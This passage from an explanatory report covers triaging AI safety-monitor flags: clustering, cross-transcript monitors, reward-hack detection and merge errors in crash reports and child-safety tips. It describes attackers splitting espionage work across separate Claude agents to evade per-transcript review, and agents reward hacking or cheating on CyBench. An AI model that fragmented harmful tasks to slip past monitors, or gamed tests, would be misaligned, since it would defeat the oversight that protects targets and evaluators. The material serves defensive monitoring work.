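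Clusters with low ratings but many flags pointed to false alarms. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with job applications, perhaps because CVs contain the kind of personal details people use to track someone. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and harmless programming questions related to security. Clusters with high ratings but few flags pointed to missed harm. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

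Correcting one such mistake can remove many flags at once. Suppose 200 of the improved monitor's 1,090 daily flags in the worked example are on harmless job applications. Retraining the monitor to stop flagging them would save 33 hours of reading a day and reduce the reviewers needed from 23 to 19. Dismissing the 200 flags as a group would save the same time that day, but the monitor would raise another 200 the next day.

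Before making the change, the company should check that the group is harmless, because someone could be using a CV to stalk its owner. If reviewers read 20 of the 200 flags and find no real case, the other 180 could still include as many as 26 (using a 95% limit), more than a quarter of the day's real flags. Reading all 200 would take 33 hours, but the change would save that much time in a single day.

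Catching harm that the classifiers had missed adds to the review queue instead. If the classifiers went from flagging 31% of the conversations in a harmful cluster to flagging 90%, that cluster would produce almost three times as many flags.

Comparing averages reveals only mistakes that affect much of a cluster. If 99 conversations are rated 1 and one is rated 5, the average is 1.04 and the cluster looks harmless. The method also relies on Claude's ratings being correct. Claude and human raters largely agreed on which of 200 conversations were more harmful (rank correlation 0.84). But if both Claude and the classifiers miss some kind of harm, clusters of conversations with that harm will still look harmless.

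### Later uses and the cost of upkeep

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for misuse that nobody had anticipated. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude selected conversations about American politics, and Clio clustered them. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system, but staff examined some clusters more closely and removed accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

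Researchers can apply the same method to other attributes by changing the first question. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. To learn how the investigators worked, they had a model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then clustered the summaries and combined the clusters into 14 strategies. Reading all those transcripts at 10 minutes each would have taken one person about seven years. The best investigator mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario to see how its target responded. One rewarded for findings that looked concerning often pressed its targets to confess. Misplacing a few transcripts would hardly affect such a comparison, but misplacing even one in a review queue could mean missing an incident.

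A research project can cluster its transcripts once, but a review queue receives new flags every day. If a company rebuilt all its clusters daily, their boundaries would move, and reviewers could lose track of which clusters they had already judged. Dar's system avoids this by assigning new steps in an agent's work to the nearest existing cluster. This takes little computation, but Dar warns that agents' behaviour may change so much that the old clusters no longer fit the new data.

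The Oracle system sorts each new complaint more carefully, by finding the five nearest clusters and having a language model choose one or reject them all. Pattnayak and colleagues estimate that the model calls cost $60 to $70 for the first 90,000 chats, then about $1.40 a day for 500 new ones. Over 90 days, the system split clusters 61 times because they had become too broad, and a language model approved 31 of 43 proposed mergers. At that rate per new chat, sorting 100,000 flags a week would cost about $280 a week if the transcripts were as short as support chats.

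Complaints that match no cluster wait in a pool until at least ten similar ones have arrived. This is reasonable for customer support, but a safety team using the same rule might not notice a new kind of attack until the tenth flag. Assigning every flag to the nearest cluster could be worse, because reviewers would miss the new attack if they had already marked that cluster as a known false alarm. A company can reduce this risk by immediately sending a person any flag that matches no cluster or lies unusually far from the centre of its assigned cluster.

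## Finding violations spread across many transcripts: the Meerkat system

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for espionage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the group split its work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign had about thirty targets and that Anthropic identified it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

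A reviewer who judges flags one at a time could dismiss every transcript in such a campaign without misjudging any of them. More time or skill wouldn't help, because the evidence isn't in any single transcript. Clio's clusters can group related conversations, but someone still has to look inside the right cluster and work out what its conversations show together. Meerkat uses an AI agent for much of that search.

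### How Meerkat searches a collection

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (2026), which uses "trace" to mean transcript, describes Meerkat. The user describes in ordinary language what counts as a violation. The system then groups the transcripts by similarity, and an AI agent searches the groups, spending more effort on those that look promising. The agent can follow a lead from one transcript to similar ones, and it needs no example of the violation to start from.

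Meerkat groups transcripts because no model could examine every combination that might amount to a violation. A collection of 1,000 transcripts contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. The paper contrasts Meerkat with judges that read one transcript at a time, which miss violations visible only across several, and with agents that search without grouping, which can't cover a large collection.

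Tests of Meerkat covered misuse by users, misalignment (an AI system working against the people it serves) and task gaming, which includes reward hacking. Meerkat detected violations better than the baseline monitors in all three settings. To confirm a violation spread across several transcripts, a reviewer needs those transcripts and an explanation of how they connect, because any one of them may look harmless on its own.

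### Adding up weak suspicions

Meerkat searches transcripts that already exist. Brown and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Meerkat's, built a later monitor that looks for the same kind of evidence while agents are still running. It works in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads each new request, with the conversation so far, and scores its suspiciousness from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model places the conversation among the existing clusters. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
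3. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, with exact copies removed and the highest scores first.
4. The system adds up the *k* highest scores in the cluster. If the total passes a threshold, and at least *k* conversations also pass a minimum score, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. It also does this whenever a single request scores high but not high enough to be refused outright.
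5. The model decides whether to refuse the new request.

The system stays fast because it compares each request with the centres of the clusters instead of with every earlier conversation. With a million earlier conversations in 5,000 clusters, it would make 5,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. About 99% of traffic never reaches the model that reads conversations together, and the added delay for that traffic is negligible.

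To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues mixed simulated attacks, each spread over several conversations, into records of harmless coding and web tasks. They compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but processed one conversation at a time. Recall here is the share of attacks in which a monitor refused at least one harmful request, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which it refused anything.

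| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Pooled across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Pooled across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Pooled across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows matter most for workload. One test had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At 85% recall, the standard monitor would wrongly stop about 2,450 of the harmless conversations, and the pooled monitor about 1,170. If people spent 10 minutes reviewing each one, the pooled monitor would save them more than 200 hours but still leave them 195 hours of false alarms.

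These recall figures count attacks, so they are not comparable with METR's, which count transcripts. An attack spread over 20 conversations counts as caught if the monitor stops one of them, even if the other 19 have already gone through. The monitor did tend to intervene about 30% earlier than the standard one, according to Brown and colleagues' summary.

### Forty weak flags

Suppose a monitor raises 40 flags in one day, each on a different account. Some of the flagged agents listed the servers of a hospital group, others checked whether a set of logins still worked, and the rest wrote programs to read the group's file formats. Each flag scores 0.4, just enough to enter the review queue.

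In the worked example, 23 reviewers share the day's queue of 1,090 flags, so each reviewer sees fewer than two of the 40 on average. These look like routine system administration, so she closes them. If only one such flag in fifty is part of anything harmful, each reviewer is making the right decision given what she knows.

Now suppose that the company pools scores as Brown and colleagues do, with *k* set to 10, a minimum score of 0.3 and a threshold of 3.8 for the total. (These values are invented.) The first nine flags add up to 3.6, which is below the threshold. The tenth brings the total to 4.0, so a language model reads those ten transcripts together before the other thirty arrive. By the end of the day, the model has found two patterns that no single transcript could show: all 40 accounts were working on the same hospital group, and lists that an agent produced in one account kept appearing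 a few minutes later in the opening request of another.

The 40 flags aren't independent evidence of an attack, because one innocent fact could explain them all. A contractor moving the hospital to new servers could have 40 employees doing exactly these jobs. Multiplying the flags' likelihood ratios as if they were independent would therefore overstate the evidence. Even if each flag were only twice as likely in an attack as in ordinary work, the product would be a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, in favour of an attack.

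Weighing the group as a whole is better. If one group like this in 1,000 is a coordinated attack, the starting odds are 1 to 999. Suppose that a shared target is 50 times as likely in an attack as in an innocent group, and that among groups with a shared target, accounts are 200 times as likely to pass lists to each other if the group is an attack. The odds become 10,000 to 999, or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the links between the transcripts, and very little comes from having 40 transcripts instead of 20.

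The remaining 9% includes the possibility of the contractor. The reviewer can't rule that out by reading more transcripts, but a call to the hospital might settle it. She would also have to check each account before closing it, because strong evidence that a group contains an attack doesn't prove that all 40 members took part. One may be a hospital technician whose ordinary work looked similar.

A reviewer who reads the 40 flags separately spends 400 minutes and dismisses all of them. If the model's report lists six transcripts that show the lists being passed between accounts, she can check the main claim in an hour, though clearing or confirming the other 34 accounts will take longer.

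### Reading transcripts side by side

Comparison can also help when each transcript contains all the evidence needed to judge it, because an odd way of passing a test stands out more next to several ordinary attempts. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) measured this effect in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They used TRACE, the collection of 517 coding transcripts (249 of them harmless) on which Quan and colleagues' monitors also did poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the candidate transcripts, and three software engineers checked them and rejected about a fifth.

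The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. These are macro F1 scores, not the share of reward hacks the model caught, although Deshpande and colleagues call them detection rates. F1 combines precision *p* and recall *r* as 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*), so it is high only if both are high. Macro F1 averages the F1 for spotting hacks with the F1 for recognising harmless runs.

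The models did better when a larger share of the group was harmless, probably because they had more normal behaviour to compare with. The groups were at most 90% harmless. That is close to the mix in a queue where eleven out of twelve flags are false, so the result is encouraging for reviewing flags in batches. We can infer much less from it about searching unflagged traffic, where bad transcripts are far rarer. Even in groups, the models still struggled with hacks that could be recognised only by understanding the task's purpose.

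### The audit of public benchmarks

Meerkat's developers also tried it on published results from agent benchmarks, where nobody had planted the violations. One of these benchmarks was CyBench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a secret piece of text. Meerkat found nearly four times as many examples of reward hacking in the CyBench results as earlier audits had.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, had carried out one such audit, which Hamin and Edelman describe in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. CAISI used an AI tool for analysing transcripts to look for agents that had solved CyBench exercises by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. CAISI found three cases by GPT-5, one by o3, and none by the other nine models it listed.

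If CAISI's count of four were the baseline, "nearly four times as many" would mean about 15 cases, and a few disputed cases would change the ratio substantially. CAISI also counted only cases where answers were found on the internet, so a search for every kind of reward hacking could find more cases without being better at finding that kind. The result does show that an earlier AI-assisted audit can miss cases in a benchmark's transcripts.

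The audit's other main finding was cheating, across more than 1,000 transcripts, that was built into the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and files. If a developer writes this software to give the model help the benchmark forbids, the model itself may do nothing wrong. A monitor looking for model misbehavior could then pass every transcript, and a reviewer who opened one might mistake the extra help for part of the task. An innocent explanation is much less plausible when the same help appears in many of one developer's runs and in no other developer's.

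These transcripts may reflect only a few incidents, since a single decision by a developer can affect every run of a benchmark. Reading all of them at 10 minutes each would take 167 hours. A reviewer could instead inspect the software once, if it is public, and then read 60 transcripts chosen at random. If all 60 contained the forbidden help, she could be fairly confident that at least 95% of the whole set did. Those ten hours of reading would be enough to justify throwing out the benchmark score, though she would need to investigate further to learn who knew about the cheating.

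### Where the search can fail

Clustering helps only if it puts related transcripts where one reader can see them together. Suppose the 40 hospital flags fell into five clusters of eight, perhaps because the embedding model gave more weight to the type of work than to the target. No cluster would contain the ten suspicious conversations that the rule requires, and the company would again dismiss all 40 flags separately. Brown and colleagues reduce this risk by assigning each request to several related clusters instead of one.

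Embedding summaries that omit proper nouns, as Clio's do, would lose the hospital's name, which is the most useful link between these accounts.

Some violations are spread across transcripts whose text has nothing in common. One account might ask to have a letter translated, another for help with a spreadsheet and a third for a train timetable, all in preparation for the same fraud. Grouping transcripts by meaning wouldn't put these together. The link might be a shared payment card or the timing of the requests, so the company would have to group by those records instead, much as Anthropic's user reports group by account. Brown and colleagues say that their monitor helps when the fragments of an attack leave enough repeated, related evidence, but that it doesn't solve the problem.

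The pooled monitor's advantage also shrank in the tests as the number of harmless conversations grew, and even the larger set had one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones. In the worked example, only one transcript in 10,000 is bad. A false positive rate of 1.47% on that day's million transcripts would produce about 14,700 false flags, more than thirteen times what 23 reviewers can clear. The company would need much stricter thresholds, and these tests don't show how much of the advantage would remain.

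Models can read only a limited amount at once because longer inputs take more computing. Deshpande and colleagues used groups of no more than ten transcripts because several of their models could take in only 200,000 tokens, even though the transcripts averaged 26 messages. A single million-token agent run would not fit in those models. A system that searches long runs therefore has to work from excerpts or summaries, which may omit the only detail connecting two transcripts.

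## How merging reports can hide separate incidents: crash reports and child-safety tips

The main danger of grouping flags is over-merging, which puts separate incidents into one group. The opposite error, splitting, puts flags from one incident into several groups, so reviewers repeat work and the company may count one incident as many.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how often over-merging happens with AI transcripts. The tests of Clio and ProbeAgent did not use flags that people had traced to particular events. Better evidence comes from software crash reports and tips about child abuse, although both are easier to compare than long records of an agent's work.

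### Measuring both errors

A common way to score groups of flags is to look at pairs. Pairwise precision is the share of pairs within the same group that come from the same incident. Pairwise recall is the share of pairs from the same incident that the system put in the same group. Merging separate incidents lowers precision, and splitting one incident across groups lowers recall.

Suppose a group contains 200 flags on agents that used passwords nobody had given them. Of these, 196 come from an automated test agent that harmlessly logged in to a practice server, and four come from an agent that broke into the payroll database. A group of *n* flags contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so this one has 19,900. Of those, 19,110 pair two practice-server flags and 6 pair two payroll flags. Pairwise precision is therefore 19,116 / 19,900, or 96%, and recall is 100%.

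Suppose another system keeps the payroll flags separate but splits the practice-server flags into two groups of 98. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is only 50%. The first system has a higher F1 score, which combines the two measures, by 0.98 to 0.66. But the first system's mistake could hide a break-in, while the second system's mistake only creates an extra group that takes a reviewer a few minutes to check.

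The scores are misleading because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of an incident's size, so large incidents affect the scores far more than small ones. A company should also count how many incidents have no group of their own. In this example, the first system hides one incident out of two and the second hides none.

### Reading a few flags from a large group

A reviewer could try to catch such mistakes by reading a few flags from each group. If she reads five of the 200 at random, the first has a 196 in 200 chance of being a practice-server flag, the second then has a 195 in 199 chance, and so on. The chance that she sees no payroll flag is:

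(196 × 195 × 194 × 193 × 192) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 0.903

She misses the break-in 90% of the time. If she reads *n* flags, the chance of missing all four payroll flags is:

((200 − *n*) × (199 − *n*) × (198 − *n*) × (197 − *n*)) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197)

This first drops below 5% when *n* is 105. To have a 95% chance of finding the break-in, she would have to read more than half the group, which takes 17.5 hours at 10 minutes per flag. She would have to read 190 flags if the break-in had produced only one, and still 51 if it had produced ten.

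Reading "representative" flags can be worse than reading random ones, because software often picks the flags closest to the group's centre. Suppose the practice-server flags all lie near one point and the payroll flags lie at a distance *d* from it. Since the payroll flags make up only 2% of the group, the centre is about 0.02*d* from the practice-server flags and 0.98*d* from the payroll flags. A reviewer who opens the five most central flags will miss the break-in, while one who opens five random flags has about a 10% chance of seeing it.

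In this case, a reviewer who opened the five most distant flags would see the break-in immediately. But that works only if the embeddings reflect the difference between the incidents. If the transcripts are nearly identical except for the server name, the payroll flags may be in the middle of the group.

### How Windows sorts crash reports

Programmers can eventually tell which crash reports belonged together, because if one fix stops two crashes, they had the same cause. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes ten years of Windows Error Reporting, a Microsoft system that had collected billions of reports from about a billion computers. The system sorts reports into "buckets", and ideally each bucket would hold all the reports caused by one bug and no others.

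The system uses two kinds of rules. Expanding rules add buckets to keep different bugs apart, for example by including the program's name and version in the bucket's label. Condensing rules reduce the number of buckets to group reports of the same bug. One condensing rule combines crashes in which a program tried to use a component that Windows had already removed from memory. The system's servers applied about 500 sorting rules, and Microsoft was adding roughly one a week.

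Some over-merging came from missing information. Unlike newer versions of Windows, Windows XP couldn't trace which task was holding up the others when a program froze, so the reporting system put every freeze of the same program version into one bucket, whatever the cause. Summaries without proper nouns, like Clio's, could cause the same problem in a review queue.

Glerum and colleagues used reports from a test version of Microsoft Office to estimate how often the rules split one bug across several buckets. Splitting put up to 17.7% of Outlook reports and 36.8% of PowerPoint reports in the wrong bucket. These are upper limits because the researchers counted every report that was alone in its bucket as a mistake. In their experience, real bugs always occurred more than once. A safety team can't assume this, since a serious incident may produce a single flag.

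Glerum and colleagues say that over-merging happened "to a much smaller degree" than splitting. When they improved the rules for crashes of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, between 0.01% and 3.7% of each month's reports moved to another bucket. But over-merging is harder to notice than splitting. Programmers discover a split when they investigate a second bucket and recognise the bug from the first. They discover that a bucket holds two bugs only if they keep looking after finding a satisfactory explanation for it. The difference between the two error rates may therefore be smaller than it appeared.

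Later crash reports could also help Microsoft correct some of these mistakes. If a bucket held two bugs and programmers fixed one, crashes from the other would continue and soon dominate the new reports. The same could happen when a company fixes one recurring fault in an AI model and another persists. But a break-in at the payroll database may happen only once, and any further reports would come too late to protect the data.

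### When two bugs share a signature

Software testers have measured over-merging more directly. In fuzzing, they feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs until some make it crash. One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so fuzzing tools give each crash a signature and treat crashes that share a signature as duplicates.

Many tools build the signature from the call stack, the list of functions that were running at the time of the crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), by Klees and colleagues, shows why the number of functions in the signature matters. In its example, a function called "format" damages some text and passes it to "prepare", which passes it to "output", where the program crashes. A signature with those three functions identifies the bug correctly. A longer signature would also include the function that called "format", so one bug would be counted as two if "format" had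 two callers. A signature with only the last two functions would merge the bug with any other that sent damaged text through "prepare".

Klees and colleagues tested such signatures on cxxfilt, a small utility for programmers. They identified nine bugs by running the crashing inputs on successive versions of the program to see which change stopped each crash. They compared these bugs with signatures made from the last three functions. The table gives the results for six of the nine.

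| Bug | Crashing inputs | Signatures | Signatures that no other crash shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 343 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 4 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 1 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 4 |

In total there were 595 signatures for nine bugs, or about 66 per bug. Another method, which treats a crash as new when the program reaches it by a new route through the code, counted 57,044 crashes as different.

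Despite all this splitting, about 16% of the signatures matched crashes with different causes. Both crashes from bug G had signatures that other crashes shared, so a team that kept one example of each signature could have discarded both and missed the bug. Splitting reports into many groups therefore doesn't ensure that each group contains only one incident.

The other eight bugs each had at least one signature of their own, so a team that examined every signature would have found them. Bug F had only one such signature among its 232 crashes. Bug I had four, though it caused only ten crashes, so rarity alone did not hide a bug. These results come from one program, and Klees and colleagues say it remains an open question whether other programs behave the same way.

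The experiment also suggests that some splitting is worth accepting. Reading one crash for each of the 595 signatures would cover about 1% of the crashing inputs. A stricter rule that doubled the number of groups would still save about 98% of the reading, and might have given bug G its own group.

Stricter rules don't always help, because a crash can occur far from its cause. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a study of fuzzing for firmware, the software built into devices, gives an example of each error. In one pair of crashes, the same bug produced different call stacks because the processor had paused for another task at a different moment. In another pair, two different bugs overwrote the same stored value, and a tool that grouped crashes by their symptoms could merge them. Similarly, two agents may delete the same database, one by accident and one because a user asked it to do damage, and a monitor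 that marks only the deletion will produce two flags that look alike.

Later researchers have tested grouping in ways that give small incidents more weight. *FuzzerAid* (2022) checked its groups against the developers' fixes and used at most 250 crashes per bug, so that the most common bugs could not dominate the result. *GPTrace* (2025) compares crashes using embeddings from a language model. It scores each bug separately for overcounting and undercounting, and its scores for both were low. An older tool, Crashwalk, overcounted bugs whenever their call stacks differed even slightly, and GPTrace avoided much of this splitting.

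*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, describes tools that group crashes at two levels of detail by giving each crash two signatures. The coarse signature uses only function names and tends to group dissimilar crashes together, while the fine one adds line numbers and the whole call stack. A review team could divide its flags in the same way, browsing the coarse groups and reading one flag from each fine subgroup. If the 200 password flags formed 12 subgroups, one of them consisting of the payroll flags, a reviewer would find the break-in after reading at most 12 flags instead of probably needing 105.

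Crash studies can't show how finely a safety team should divide its flags, because reports resolved by the same fix share a cause but not necessarily an event. If one fault in an AI model led to password thefts at three companies, grouping the thefts together would be correct by the standards of crash reporting. A safety team would consider them over-merged, because somebody has to investigate and warn each company.

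### Bundled tips about child exploitation

Tips about child sexual exploitation often raise this problem, because many people may share the same image for different reasons. US law requires online platforms to report child sexual exploitation material to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, analyses the reports and makes them available to police.

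One meme led to a million reports in a single day, according to The Independent's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline*. Some people had shared it as a joke and others out of outrage. NCMEC took weeks to clear the backlog, which it did by making the images easier to cluster.

Repeated reports can also make recipients distrust everything else from the same source. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) covers testimony by Fallon McNulty, who heads NCMEC's work on exploited children. She said that Meta had reported viral content "over and over again", and that about two-thirds of the specialised police units in the United States had at one time declined its tips because of their poor quality. Duplicates were only one of several complaints, and McNulty also noted recent improvement. Still, a police unit that declines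 all of a company's tips will miss the real cases among them, so splitting one incident into too many reports can also hide other incidents.

In 2024, NCMEC began letting large platforms bundle related reports, combining incidents from one viral event into a single report or a small set of reports. Souras (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer, told Congress in *Testimony of Yiota Souras* that Meta started bundling in March 2024 and was the only company using the feature a year later. The next table combines her figures with those in NCMEC's *Briefly*, a policy page on reporting by platforms.

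| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 36.2 million | 20.5 million |
| Incidents | 36.2 million (taking each report as one incident) | 29.2 million |
| "Informational" share of reports | about 50% | about 22% |
| "Informational" share of incidents | about 50% | about 46% |

Reports fell by 43%, but reported incidents fell by only 19%. Bundling accounts for about 8.7 million of the 15.7 million fewer reports. The other 7 million represent incidents that platforms did not report. Souras says the most likely reason for this drop in reported incidents was Facebook's introduction of end-to-end encryption, which stops the company from reading private messages. She warns that this drop does not mean fewer crimes took place.

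Bundling also made the reports seem to improve in quality. NCMEC marks a report as informational if it gives police too little to act on, or if it contains widely shared material that somebody appears to have passed on without malicious intent. The share of such reports fell by 28 percentage points in a year. Measured by incidents, it fell by only about 4 points, so most of the apparent improvement came from the change in counting. NCMEC could work this out because it had kept the number of incidents as well as the number of reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a headline total of 21.3 million reports for 2025, but readers can't tell from that figure alone whether incidents rose or fell.

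The same numbers suggest that nearly all the bundling happened among informational reports, which police were unlikely to investigate anyway. If 46% of the 29.2 million incidents were informational, there were about 13.4 million informational incidents, compared with 4.6 million informational reports. The difference of 8.8 million is almost exactly the reduction due to bundling.

Souras says bundling reduces the workload of NCMEC and the police. Meta (2026), in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, says it helped NCMEC and the police manage and prioritise tips. These are the views of the two organisations that introduced bundling, not measurements of the hours it saved or the offenders it may have hidden. Souras also complains in the same testimony that some platforms delay investigations by sending information in bulk. She doesn't blame bundling, but fewer reports may still contain just as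 much material for investigators to sort.

The main risk is that a bundle treats everyone who shared the same image alike, though one person may have posted it to express disgust and another may be abusing a child. According to NCMEC (2025), bundled reports still contain information on every reported user and incident, so an investigator with other evidence against an abuser could find him there. But some police agencies have chosen not to receive informational reports, so they could miss an abuser who appeared only in such a bundle.

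A technical fault at Meta shows how software can merge unrelated material. In October 2025, NCMEC noticed that some of the company's reports contained gore unrelated to child exploitation. Meta traced the problem to how its systems bundled media files, which was separate from the bundling of viral reports, and deployed a first fix in December. The gore was easy to notice, but if the fault had added an abuse image from an unrelated case, an investigator could easily have taken it for part of the same one.

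Merging reports is safer when it combines only the judgements that apply to all of them. After NCMEC staff have labelled an image or video, software recognises further copies, so staff don't have to view it each time. In 2025, platforms sent NCMEC 55.7 million images and videos, of which 21.2 million were unique, so about 62% were repeats. The label applies to every copy, but investigators can still consider each sender separately.

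### Safeguards for merged flags

Microsoft's engineers had a way to check a large group without relying on a sample. While investigating a fault in Windows, they wrote a short test that extracted one fact from a crash record, namely which task was holding a particular lock, and ran it on 10,000 records. A company could similarly have software extract the actor, time, target and method from every flag in a group. For the 200 password flags, the result might look like this:

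| | 196 flags | 4 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Automated test agent | An engineer's coding agent |
| Time | Every night for two weeks | Eleven minutes on one afternoon |
| Target | Practice server | Payroll database |
| Method | Used a password found on the disk | Used a password found on the disk |

A reviewer who read one flag from each column would find the break-in after two flags. Grouping by method alone had hidden it.

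A difference in one of these fields is a reason to read a flag, but it doesn't prove that there are two incidents. The imagined attack on the hospital group used 40 accounts, and splitting it by actor would have hidden the coordination between them. Two people could also misuse the same database on the same day, so matching fields don't prove that there is only one incident. Comparing the context of many reports can also reveal a link that their contents don't show. Glerum and colleagues found that 96% of the computers reporting a certain crash used the same third-party driver, which was far less common among Windows computers in general. The driver's maker eventually found the bug in its own code.

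A company can correct a bad merge only if it has kept the original flags and the transcripts behind them. Microsoft kept short memory records of all kernel crashes for six months, so it could sort them again whenever the rules improved. But for more than 90% of all error reports, the system collected only a bucket label, because it already had enough detailed examples. This saved a lot of storage, but if two bugs had the same label and no other data had been kept, better rules could not separate them. A company that deletes "duplicate" transcripts takes the same risk. Transcripts can contain personal information, so the company may need to limit access to the ones it keeps.

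The company should also record why it merged each flag, including the rule or model it used, the fields that matched and the name of anyone who approved the merge. If reviewers discover that a rule put the payroll break-in among harmless tests, they can search for every other group that rule created. Without the record, they would have to recheck all the groups.

The review software should let a reviewer split a group and give each part its own verdict. It should also record whether a reviewer read each flag or dismissed it as part of a group. A reviewer who closes the password group after reading five of its 200 flags has confirmed only five false alarms. If the company counted all 200 as false alarms, it would underestimate the monitor's precision, and it might then retrain the monitor to ignore break-ins like the one the reviewer missed.

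Closed groups need further checks because new flags keep joining them. Suppose 300 new flags a day match groups that reviewers have already dismissed, and ten of these involve an actor or target that is new to the group. A reviewer could read those ten in 100 minutes a day, while reading all 300 would take 50 hours. If one of the ten is a separate incident, the reviewer should reopen the group and search its older flags for the same actor or target, since earlier flags from that incident may have gone unread.

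A company can test these safeguards by planting flags from pairs of incidents that are similar but known to be separate, then counting how often the system merges them and how often a reviewer notices the mistake. Some of the planted incidents, like bug G, should have only one or two flags, because a test with only large incidents would probably miss the failures that matter most.

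## Choosing which flags people see: ranking, filtering and review capacity

After a company removes duplicates and groups similar flags, it may still have more than its reviewers can read. It then has to decide which flags people read first and which they never read. A team that has never discussed this still follows a ranking rule, such as newest first or highest score first, but the rule may be a poor one.

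### A simple ranking rule

Suppose a reviewer has a limited number of minutes and wants to prevent as much harm as possible. For each flag, let *p* be the probability that it is real, *H* the harm that a review could prevent if it is real, and *t* the minutes that the review takes. Reviewing the flag prevents *p* × *H* of harm on average, so each minute is worth:

priority = (*p* × *H*) / *t*

The table applies this to three flags, with harm in arbitrary units.

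| Flag | Probability real | Harm if real | Minutes | Expected harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 0.1 |

The reviewer should read B first, then A, then C, although C has the largest expected harm. If the queue held many flags of each kind, 40 minutes would be enough for one like C, preventing 4 units of harm on average. The same time would cover four like A (8 units) or eight like B (20 units).

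The same order is best if reviewers will eventually read every flag but harm builds up in the meantime, as when an agent is still running. Suppose each minute of delay adds harm in proportion to the flag's expected harm. Reading C before A delays A by 40 minutes, which adds 2 × 40 = 80 units of harm. Reading A before C delays C by 10 minutes, which adds 4 × 10 = 40 units, so A should go first. Scheduling researchers call this ordering Smith's rule.

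The rule can fail when a review is long compared with the time left. If only A and C are waiting and the reviewer has 40 minutes, starting with A prevents 2 units and leaves too little time for C, while reading only C would prevent 4. The reviewer loses little time this way when the queue has hundreds of short reviews.

*H* should include only harm that someone can still prevent. If an agent deleted a database last month and nobody can restore it, *H* is small, unless the review might reveal a fault that would cause more deletions.

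### When the probabilities are wrong

Most monitors give scores rather than probabilities, so a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean that a flag has an 80% chance of being real. To convert scores into probabilities, a company can have people review a few hundred flags with each score and calculate what share are real. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the flags given a probability of 0.2 turn out to be real.

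An error that affects every flag equally is harmless here, because halving all the probabilities leaves the order unchanged. Errors that affect some kinds of flag more than others can put flags in the wrong order. If flags like B are real only 10% of the time, B's priority falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and A should go first. Reviewers also see more of these errors in a sorted queue than in a random one, because flags with exaggerated probabilities tend to rise to the top.

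Small probabilities are the hardest to check. If people spend 83 hours reading 500 flags like A and find that 10 are real, the true share could still be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%. A's priority could then be as low as 0.1, the same as C's, or as high as 0.37. The harm values are even less certain, since no experiment can show that a theft of customer records is 20 times as bad as a false claim about a software test.

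### Flags that never reach the top

In the worked example, a team of 20 reviewers clears 960 flags a day and leaves 130 unread. If the reviewers follow a strict ranking instead of reading the oldest first, they read the most urgent flags the same day but never read the 130 ranked lowest. The same kinds of flag may rank lowest every day. If the company has underestimated how often those flags point to real problems, it won't find out, because it can only check its estimates against flags that people have read.

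One remedy is to raise a flag's priority as it waits. If C's priority rises by 0.01 a day, it overtakes new flags like A after 10 days and new flags like B after 40. That may be far too late, and raising priorities doesn't add reviewing time. The 40 minutes spent on C would have covered eight flags like B.

Another remedy is to reserve some time for flags drawn at random from the bottom of the ranking. This team could review 48 of them a day with five per cent of its time. Within a few weeks, those reviews would show whether low-ranked flags are real much more often than the company thought. The team would still leave 130 flags a day unread, and should record them as unread rather than as false alarms.

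### Ranking a group of flags

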